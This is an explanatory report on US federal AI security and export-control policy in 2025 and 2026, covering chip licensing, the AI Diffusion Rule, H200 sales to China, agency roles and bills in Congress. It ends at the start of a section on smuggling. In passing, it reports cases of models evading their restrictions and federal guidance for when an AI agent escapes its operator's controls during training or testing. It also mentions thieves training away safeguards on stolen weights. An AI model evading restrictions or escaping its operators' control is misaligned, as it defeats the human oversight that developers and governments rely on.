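# US federal AI security policy in 2025 and 2026 and the control of frontier model proliferation

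## How frontier AI spreads abroad, and which agencies can stop it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of them, and the newest can find and exploit flaws in software. Proliferation means the spread of this capability to foreign states, companies or groups, by any route. No single American statute deals with it. Officials rely on presidential orders, developers' voluntary agreements, and export-control law that Congress wrote mainly for goods and blueprints.

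The second Trump administration has used these instruments in conflicting ways. In 2025 it removed most of the general AI policy it inherited from President Biden, including the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to license AI chips and model weights worldwide. From spring 2026 it added its own security measures, and at least one, an order that barred foreigners from using an American company's models, went further than anything Biden had tried.

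### Five routes to a frontier model

The most familiar route is to buy chips. Developers train frontier models on many thousands of specialised processors, and whoever owns the processors can use them for any purpose, for years, without anyone monitoring them. The buyer still needs electricity, engineers, data and training methods, and must wait a long time for a working model. A government can police this route more easily than the others because chips are countable objects that cross a border, although they can later be moved to another country.

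Renting computing power gives a foreign developer much the same result as owning the chips. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes remote access as the use of chips in another company's data center, while the hardware, software and technology stay with the owner. A customer can train a model there and download the finished weights, but the owner can cut off access. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as Washington tightened chip exports to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, and data centers there sold computing time to Chinese customers. Import figures show only where the chips arrived, and the article acknowledges that some probably went on to China.

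Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards with further training, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model without stealing them. The weights do not include the methods used to produce them, so they do not give their holder a way to build the model's successor. Serving the model to many users also takes a large number of chips.

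Users reach a hosted model over the internet, while the developer keeps the model itself. An account gives a foreign user immediate access to the model's abilities without chips or expertise of their own, but the developer can read requests, refuse some of them and close the account. These controls limit a state that wants lasting capability of its own more than they limit a group that needs the model for one intrusion.

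A foreign developer can use distillation to gain lasting capabilities from this temporary access. The developer collects a hosted model's outputs in bulk and trains its own model on them. It keeps the new model's weights, and the new model acquires some of the original's abilities. How much carries over depends on the developer's base model and chips, so distillation rarely replaces the other routes.

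The routes can be used together, and closing one makes the next more valuable. For example, a Chinese company that could no longer buy chips could still rent them in Southeast Asian data centers. A foreign laboratory may also reach the frontier through its own research, which none of the five routes covers. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reports that experts soon expected other companies, some of them Chinese, to match the hacking skill of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If they are right, controls on the five routes only delay proliferation, and the length of the delay is an empirical question.

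### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorises the president to control exports of civilian items that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). ECRA exempts most of this work from the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires agencies to take public comments before a rule takes effect, so BIS can put a rule into force and take comments afterwards.

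The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to items and continue to apply after those items leave the United States. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A shipment from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and a change of user or use within one foreign country is a transfer. Either may need a US license. The regulations do not cover published software and technology, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has treated openly released model weights as outside them.

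Each controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Computers and servers that contain these chips fall under 4A090. The code and the destination together determine whether a shipment needs a license. Many of the strictest rules apply to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 countries in the group, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

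A license permits a specific transaction or series of transactions, and BIS can attach conditions. The departments of State, Defense and Energy also review applications. Officials start from a published policy of presuming approval, presuming denial or deciding case by case, so two items that both need a license can have very different chances of approval. A license exception lets an exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying for a license. Under an exception BIS created in 2023, companies could send certain weaker data-center chips abroad after notifying the agency and waiting for its answer.

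End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with an item. They require a license when the exporter knows that the item will serve a forbidden purpose, wherever it is going. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and sellers gain no protection by avoiding questions. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is an end-use control. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the records that BIS expects an exporter to keep about a foreign data center's customers. If the data center refuses to provide this information, the exporter must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

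BIS can also send a single company an is-informed letter, which requires a license for a named export from then on. In August 2022, BIS used such letters to require Nvidia and AMD to get licenses to export their best AI chips to China, and it followed with a general rule in October. A letter is fast and can stay confidential, but it binds only its recipient, so a competitor may keep selling a similar product.

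Export controls can apply to disclosures made inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee, the EAR treat the disclosure as a deemed export to that person's country. American citizens, permanent residents and certain refugees do not count as foreign persons. The Commerce Secretary's letter to Anthropic of June 12, 2026 also covered every foreign person inside the United States, as well as every location outside it, according to an Axios report summarized in Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

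The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some goods made abroad. A foreign-made item falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if it meets two conditions. It must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product, and its destination or buyer must be on the rule's list. A Taiwanese factory that etches chips with American tools may need a US license to ship those chips to China. The rule works because the factory cannot easily operate without the tools.

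The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people to whom exporters may not send specified items without a license, and license applications usually face a presumption of denial. An interagency committee adds the names. Although the list is a strong sanction against known firms, it does little to stop a firm too new to have been added, so the newer AI rules also depend on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

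To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because each one consists of a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers' published speeds usually count both already, so TPP is then the published speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 989 × 16 gives roughly 15,800. At 8 bits it runs twice as fast and the product is the same, so a designer gains nothing by quoting a different precision. In October 2023 BIS set its main threshold for a single chip at 4,800. The November 2026 rule applies to whole data centers and starts at 12,000,000, or about 750 H100s, according to The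 Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. TPP measures only peak arithmetic, not memory or the links between chips, which also affect how well a chip runs a large model.

Of the five routes, these tools suit chips best. They can also cover unpublished weights, which a company transmits like any other file. Renting out computing capacity is harder to control because the seller sends the user no commodity, software or technology. For that reason, BIS used to advise that selling capacity was not an export. WilmerHale therefore sees the November 2026 rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority under ECRA, and notes that BIS had asked Congress for a new statute on remote access. A court could still consider whether ECRA gives BIS this authority.

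### Fewer general rules, then sharper security measures

Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the Commerce Department. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended the reporting requirement but did not affect ECRA, the EAR, or the chip controls issued under them in 2022 and 2023. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to undo the policies based on Biden's order. He called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in an order against differing state laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025).

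The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025), which the administration released in July 2025, set two international aims. The first was to export the full range of American AI products, from chips and models to standards, "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", so that partners would not buy from China. The second was to deny adversaries advanced computing power. For this, the plan recommended location checks on chips, closer monitoring where diversion was likely, and pressure on allies who fill orders that American firms must refuse. CNAS (2025), a Washington research center, saw the export drive as a marked departure from Biden's reliance on restriction. The two aims are compatible only if chips sold to partners stay with those partners and are used by permitted customers. The plan's support for open-weight models is harder to reconcile with the second aim, since adversaries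 can download them too.

Klare attributes the administration's more cautious line in 2026 to Mythos's ability to find software flaws, to cases of models evading their restrictions, and to a quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses. Fudan University says the Mythos preview of April 2026 led to the order that Trump signed on June 2. Neither account says the administration gave up its dislike of general regulation, and the dates support both accounts. Some of the smaller entries below come from two White House fact sheets of June 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* and *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

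| Date | Lighter rules and promotion | Security measures |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's Executive Order 14110 | |
| Jan 23, 2025 | Executive Order 14179 starts the removal of policies based on it | |
| May 13, 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | |
| Jul 23, 2025 | AI Action Plan, with orders on data centers, federal purchasing and AI exports | |
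| Nov 24, 2025 | Genesis Mission order pools federal computing and data for science | |
| Dec 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 against differing state AI laws | |
| Jan 2026 | BIS begins case-by-case review of Nvidia H200-class chips for China | |
| Mar 2026 | White House proposes a national legislative framework | |
| Mar 2026 | | National Cyber Strategy |
| May 2026 | Eight AI companies agree to supply the Pentagon's classified networks | |
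| Jun 2, 2026 | | Executive Order 14409 sets up voluntary tests before release |
| Jun 5, 2026 | | Memorandum NSPM-11 on military and intelligence use of AI |
| Jun 12, 2026 | | Commerce letter restricts foreign access to two Anthropic models |
| Sep 29, 2026 | Six companies sign a voluntary accord on self-policing | |
| Sep 29, 2026 | Executive Order 14434 renames AI "super intelligence" | |
| Oct 4, 2026 | | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
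| Nov 19, 2026 | | BIS rule on remote access takes effect |

Since September 29, 2026, executive agencies have had to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". Older documents keep their wording, but a search for "artificial intelligence" alone will miss some newer federal documents. According to Mondaq (2026), the new term covers exactly what the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence covers, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact.

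### Who licenses, who tests and who prosecutes

BIS writes the EAR, decides license applications, sends is-informed letters and investigates violations, but it does not always set the policy. When it released the remote-access rule, BIS (2026) stated that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign of disagreement between agencies. Treasury's role is odd, since it does not regularly take part in license review.

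Commerce also tests models, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The Action Plan gave it the lead in evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, but it cannot forbid a release. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and, ExecutiveGov reports, wrote voluntary guidance with two security agencies on what to do when an AI agent escapes its operator's controls during training or testing.

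The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency, now makes the key decision about cyber capabilities. Under the White House's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director determines which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order lists NIST among the offices to be consulted on the testing scheme, but not among those to be consulted on that determination. NSPM-11, issued three days later, requires NSA, the departments of War and Energy, and the Director of National Intelligence to form voluntary partnerships with companies to guard against theft and "malicious distillation attacks". According to Fudan University, these partnerships include shared intelligence, help with vetting staff and stronger data-center security.

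The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, can issue binding directives only to civilian federal agencies. Its work is mostly defensive, such as hardening government networks and helping hospitals, banks and utilities get protective tools. Treasury leads a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also designs the voluntary testing scheme jointly with NSA and CISA. These efforts reduce the damage if a model reaches a foreign user, but they don't prevent it from getting there.

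In the White House, the National Security Council brings the departments to a common position, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) supplies technical advice. The Action Plan called for both offices to work with Commerce to explore location checks on chips. The Justice Department prosecutes willful violations of ECRA, which carry up to 20 years in prison, and the June 2 order directed the Attorney General to prioritize cases of hacking with AI.

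The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it. His deputies are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). It met on October 15 and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day clock, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027. At the same meeting, the Force asked the president's outside science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

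The Super Intelligence Force's committees deal with incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to Clayton in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. That list does not include export licensing, and none of the Force's four leaders comes from Commerce. The White House said the members discussed no new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The charter does raise the question of whether laboratories should be legally required to report breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to media reports cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. With such a requirement, the government would learn sooner about stolen weights or an abused account. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacks a durable strategy backed by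 authority from Congress. For now the Force can make recommendations, and companies that want to ship chips abroad still deal with BIS.

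## Deciding which chips may be sold to which countries

Export controls meant to keep frontier computing power from a country's rivals have to define forbidden sales in terms that an exporter can apply to a single order. They can restrict sales based on the chip's performance, the destination country, the quantity or the buyer. US rules have combined these criteria since 2022, and the disputes of 2025 and 2026 were largely about how to combine them.

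Performance is the easiest criterion to verify, because a laboratory can test a chip before export and the result doesn't depend on the customer. But manufacturers can design chips to fall just within the limit. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800 after the October 2022 rule, and again with the H20 after BIS tightened the limits a year later. A fixed limit also becomes outdated, because the best chip of 2023 is ordinary three years later, though it still trains models.

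A limit by country is simple to enforce at the border and lets allies buy freely. But it misses a Chinese company that owns a data center in Malaysia, and it offends the countries it restricts. A cap on quantity lets small orders through without review, since a university may need a few hundred chips while a developer needs tens of thousands to train a frontier model. But someone has to add up every seller's shipments, and a buyer can split its orders among affiliates. Vetting the buyer addresses the actual risk most directly, but it depends on what officials know about the company, and a commercial firm that passes may later work for the army.

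### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's last major chip rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, based export limits mainly on destination and quantity. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it on January 13, 2025, a week before Trump took office. Exporters had 120 days from publication to comply with most of it.

The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, could receive chips without a cap. Officials would continue to presume denial of export licenses for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5. BIS limited the total number of chips that could go to each of the remaining countries, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts at about 120. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial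 Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the quota as 790,000,000 TPP per country. That is about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its country's quota by giving the US government certain assurances.

The caps had two kinds of exception. A single customer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, enough for a university or a hospital chain, and these orders did not count against the country's quota. Large data-center companies could apply to become validated end users, which let them buy chips without separate licenses once BIS had approved them. A validated company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could build almost anywhere if it kept at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in that top group and no more than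 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep half in the United States. A company from the middle group could be approved only for a particular country, under a separate allowance that grew over time.

These shares reflect the rule's purpose, which was for the middle group to use American AI, but mostly from data centers in allied countries or owned by companies from them.

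Most objections came from or concerned the middle group, which included Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. A data center in Poland therefore faced a quota that one in Germany did not, and the European Commission objected to this split within its single market. Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft argued that customers who could not count on American chips would turn to Chinese ones. That prediction depended on Chinese suppliers having enough chips to export, and it was never tested.

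On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the duties began, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It objected to the burden on companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had placed in its second tier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS also promised a formal rescission and a replacement. BIS did not rescind the rule until November 2026, so it remained in the regulations, unenforced, for eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a lack of clarity about the parts of the rule that had only restated older guidance. The China rules of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force, so exporters still had to comply with those chip controls.

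BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day, and they were stricter than the announcement. In the first, BIS warned that Huawei had probably made its Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips in breach of American export rules, so anyone who used or traded them without authorization risked a penalty. In the second, it warned that suppliers of chips used to train AI models for companies from China or another D:5 country might need a license if they knew the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This warning also covered firms that rent out computing power. The third listed signs that a buyer might pass chips on, such as having no history before late 2022. Such guidance creates no new license requirement, but it makes it harder for a company to claim later that it did not know.

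### From the H20 to the H200

While BIS was dismantling the worldwide caps, it also briefly tightened controls on chip sales to China. On April 9, 2025, officials told Nvidia that it would need a license to ship the H20 there, which the company disclosed in a securities filing six days later. The officials said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

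In July, Nvidia said that officials had assured it they would grant the licenses after all. In August, it became public that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales in China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to this share. The arrangement's legal basis was weak because ECRA forbids fees for license applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 and summoned Nvidia to answer questions about the chip's security, so there was little revenue to share.

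On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200, and AMD its MI325X, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25 percent cut. According to press reports compiled in Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had come to believe that a complete ban was speeding up China's own chip industry, and that selling a chip one generation old might slow it without giving away the American lead. Trump himself spoke of jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. These aims call for different policies, since the government would raise the most revenue by selling as many chips as it could, but to slow Huawei it would sell just enough to take Huawei's customers.

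### What the January 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into law on January 15, 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the exporter supplies a set of certifications. Without the certifications, the presumption of denial still applies. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which stops manufacturers from designing new chips for China that fall just below the limits.

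The change applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A presumption of denial still applies to shipments from a warehouse in Taiwan and to sales to a Chinese company's data center in any third country.

For each product, the exporter must show that the computing power it sends to China and Macau is no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States since the product first went on sale there. If American customers had bought two million H200s since the launch, up to one million could go to China and Macau, even if Americans had stopped ordering them. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order and that its suppliers will not divert factory capacity from chips for American users.

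An independent laboratory must confirm the specifications of every shipment, though it may test a sample rather than every chip. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and hold no stake in any party to the sale. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

The remaining conditions concern the buyer. The chips may not go to military or military-intelligence users, or to users working on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The buyer must describe how it guards the building and screens its own customers. If it rents out the chips, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located, or have a parent company, in China or any of seven other places. The buyer may not give model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license unless BIS agrees.

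These duties are unusually detailed, but a US exporter gets most of the information it must certify from the Chinese buyer, who has an incentive to give whatever answers will get the sale approved. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications but does not explain how it would discover that a Chinese company had copied model weights to an undisclosed partner. The performance test and the sales ratio are much sounder because the evidence for both is in the United States.

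The government's 25 percent comes from a tariff on imported chips, which Trump imposed under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, a law on imports that threaten national security. The export rule, issued at the same time, does not mention the 25 percent, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it uses the same performance thresholds as the tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they must come to the United States for testing before they can go to China. The tariff is collected when they arrive in the United States. Because it is formally a tax on imports, it avoids the constitutional problem of the 15 percent arrangement.

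### Three Nvidia chips and one from AMD

The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is:

148 × 16 = 2,368

Nvidia's H200 can perform 989 trillion operations per second, and its B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, about 2,250 trillion. AMD's MI325X, which the BIS rule names alongside the H200, reaches 1,307 trillion. These speeds exclude the doubling that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

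| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sale to China under the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,912 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

BIS seems to have picked the two products first and then set the TPP limit of 21,000 just above the stronger one, the MI325X, whose TPP works out to 88 less than the limit. With the H20, Nvidia instead fitted a chip to an existing limit. Under the October 2023 rules, a data-center chip of the H20's size was controlled if its TPP was 2,400 or more, and the H20's is 2,368.

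By this measure, an H200 has 6.7 times the power of an H20, and a B200 has 2.3 times the power of an H200. The H20 and H200 differ far less in memory bandwidth, which matters most when a trained model generates text, because the chip must reread the weights for each piece of text. The H20 was therefore weak for training but quite good for serving users. This is why a control based on TPP alone had allowed its sale, and why the April 2025 letter addressed bandwidth.

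### What reached China

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million AI chips that companies had asked to send to China, according to license records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, published the records on November 19, 2026, under a power that ECRA gives his committee. Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, which together make up 31 percent of the approved chips. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it says work with the Chinese military. Being on that list does not by itself bar a company from buying chips, whereas being on BIS's Entity List would. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips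 To China*, doubted that Commerce had done any serious security review. Commerce replied that its rule adds significant national-security requirements.

If every approved chip had been an H200, the approvals would have totaled 13.9 billion TPP, nearly 18 times the basic quota the Diffusion Rule would have given Poland or India.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the approved chips had shipped as of May. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China. On November 17 the company announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Huang had resigned days before, after reports about his relationship with a businesswoman whom American officials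 suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies.

Beijing caused most of the delay in the first half of the year. When Trump announced the policy, Chinese regulators called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, asked how many chips they wanted and considered requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well. By January, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, was saying that China was rejecting the H200. In May, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* cited a Reuters report that ten approved companies could buy up to 75,000 chips each but had pulled back after guidance from their government. Beijing worried, among other things, that someone could tamper with the chips while they passed through the United States, as the tariff and testing require.

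Beijing relaxed its restrictions slightly in the summer, letting companies buy a limited number of chips for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. It wanted them to run finished models on Chinese processors. The first deliveries followed in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that companies still had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. The American rule leaves them few lawful places to put those chips, because it still presumes denial of license applications for Chinese-owned sites in third countries. Hong Kong is an exception because the EAR treat it as part of China.

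That may explain where the chips went. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November, according to its report, which CNA published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 in the October quarter, the $2.4 billion in its accounts would come to $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia still owned most of these chips, or it booked the sales elsewhere or in another period, or the estimate is too high.

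The same report says that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion. That is more than ten times the value of the quarter's licensed sales, and an official who tracked only H200 licenses would have missed it.

### Whether to sell

Those who favor sales argue that customers who build on American chips also adopt the software that runs on them, which makes it hard to switch. They also argue that foreign revenue funds research into the next generation of chips, and that cutting off supply would leave Huawei a market protected from American competition. A former congressman makes this case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He compares chip restrictions to his 1998 vote to control commercial satellites as munitions,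 to which foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

The Huawei figures support his argument less than he thinks. In the first half of 2026, Washington was approving sales of hundreds of thousands of H200s, and Beijing was holding them back. Huawei would have had much the same protected market under either American policy. Beijing is also unlikely to let its companies become dependent on American chips. It reserves those chips for training, where Chinese industry cannot yet meet the need, and steers the rest of the demand to Chinese chips, which keeps customers for Huawei.

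The claim that Nvidia needs sales to China to fund its research is also weak at the present scale. Licensed Hopper sales to China made up about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter, and its profit more than doubled over the year to $65.3 billion. Nvidia could lose these sales without cutting its research, although a fully open Chinese market would be worth far more.

Opponents argue that computing power is what Chinese developers lack most. Those developers already have engineers, electricity and published methods, so each additional chip leads fairly directly to better models or more users. Mast told a hearing in January that if Nvidia sold its chips freely to the Chinese Communist Party, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that witnesses at the same hearing did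 not think China was about to take the lead, but also feared that more American chips would speed up its AI and its military programs. After a classified briefing in April, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee declared that the chip controls had strengthened America's advantage, though outsiders cannot check the evidence for that.

Prices are better evidence because they don't depend on what officials believe. One of Reuters' sources said that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier. Blackwell servers, which no one may lawfully sell there, cost more than 20 million yuan. Over roughly the same period, Huawei nearly doubled its shipments. The fact that H200 server prices tripled while domestic supply grew so fast suggests that demand is well above what Chinese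 factories can make.

If Huawei sells every chip it can produce, an imported H200 adds to China's total supply rather than displacing a Chinese chip, and the argument that sales would slow Huawei down fails. If Huawei had unsold chips, the H200 would take its customers and some of its research money. The prices suggest that Huawei can sell all it produces in 2026, but they could change once China has more production capacity.

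The figures above allow a rough estimate of how much the sales would add. If Huawei keeps up its pace, it will ship about 1.14 million chips in 2026. The estimate generously assumes that each equals an H200.

| H200-class chips added | Increase over Huawei's output for 2026 |
|---|---|
| 200,000 (Beijing's reported ceiling) | 17% |
| 880,000 (approved by May) | 77% |
| 3.4 million (requested) | 297% |

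If a Huawei chip does only half the work of an H200, the percentages double. The calculation leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, rented capacity abroad, smuggled chips and everything China already owns, so it overstates the effect on the country's total computing power. It also assumes that Chinese factories would produce the same number of chips with or without the imports. Even so, the range is wide enough to matter for policy. At Beijing's ceiling, which has been the lowest of the three limits so far, the H200 is a modest supplement, but if BIS had approved every request, it would have been China's main source of new computing power.

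### Bills in Congress

BIS made the January rule without Congress and could reverse it the same way. Several bills would limit its discretion. The GAIN AI Act, by Republican Senator Jim Banks, would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American customers before sending them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the annual defense bill at the end of 2025. A few weeks later, BIS adopted a weaker version, requiring exporters to certify that Chinese orders would not delay American ones.

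Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act that same December. He modeled it on the law for arms sales, which requires the administration to notify Congress of a sale and gives lawmakers time to block it. The bill would give them 30 days. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025), the draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20 when sold to an adversary. His committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, against the wishes of the White House, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports.

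The bill then remained pending for most of the year. By November the Senate's version of the defense bill for 2027 included it, along with the Chip Security Act on smuggling and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. Its chances improved that month because the Democrats won both houses of Congress and the Huang affair turned members of both parties against Nvidia. The administration still had not endorsed the three bills, but it had become involved in the drafting. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions on Chinese access to chips in foreign data centers.

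On December 3, 2026, the sponsors won the consent of the last committee chairman they needed to include all three in the final text. By then the AI OVERWATCH Act had changed from a review procedure into a ban. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern. Lau and colleagues, who wrote about a draft a few days earlier, call the ban permanent. The difference affects how companies plan their products, and it won't be resolved until the text is enacted.

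As Eastland describes it, the ban begins one generation above the H200. Trump already opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would put his position into law and stop him from trading those chips for concessions in a negotiation with Beijing. BIS would still decide on licenses for the H200. In early December, both houses still had to pass the defense bill, which they have passed every year for half a century.

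## Keeping exported chips out of forbidden hands

An export approval covers only the first sale. Diversion happens when a lawful buyer later passes chips to someone barred from buying them. Preventing it requires sellers to check their customers, someone to track the chips after delivery, BIS to inspect sites abroad, and investigators and prosecutors to pursue violators. All of these efforts came under scrutiny in 2026 because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and had become Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips.

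### How many chips smugglers bring into China

Nobody has directly counted the AI chips smuggled into China, but CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had entered during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because CNAS relied heavily on public reports of smuggling. The median is about a sixth of the number of chips BIS approved for China between December 2025 and May 2026. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the previous three months.

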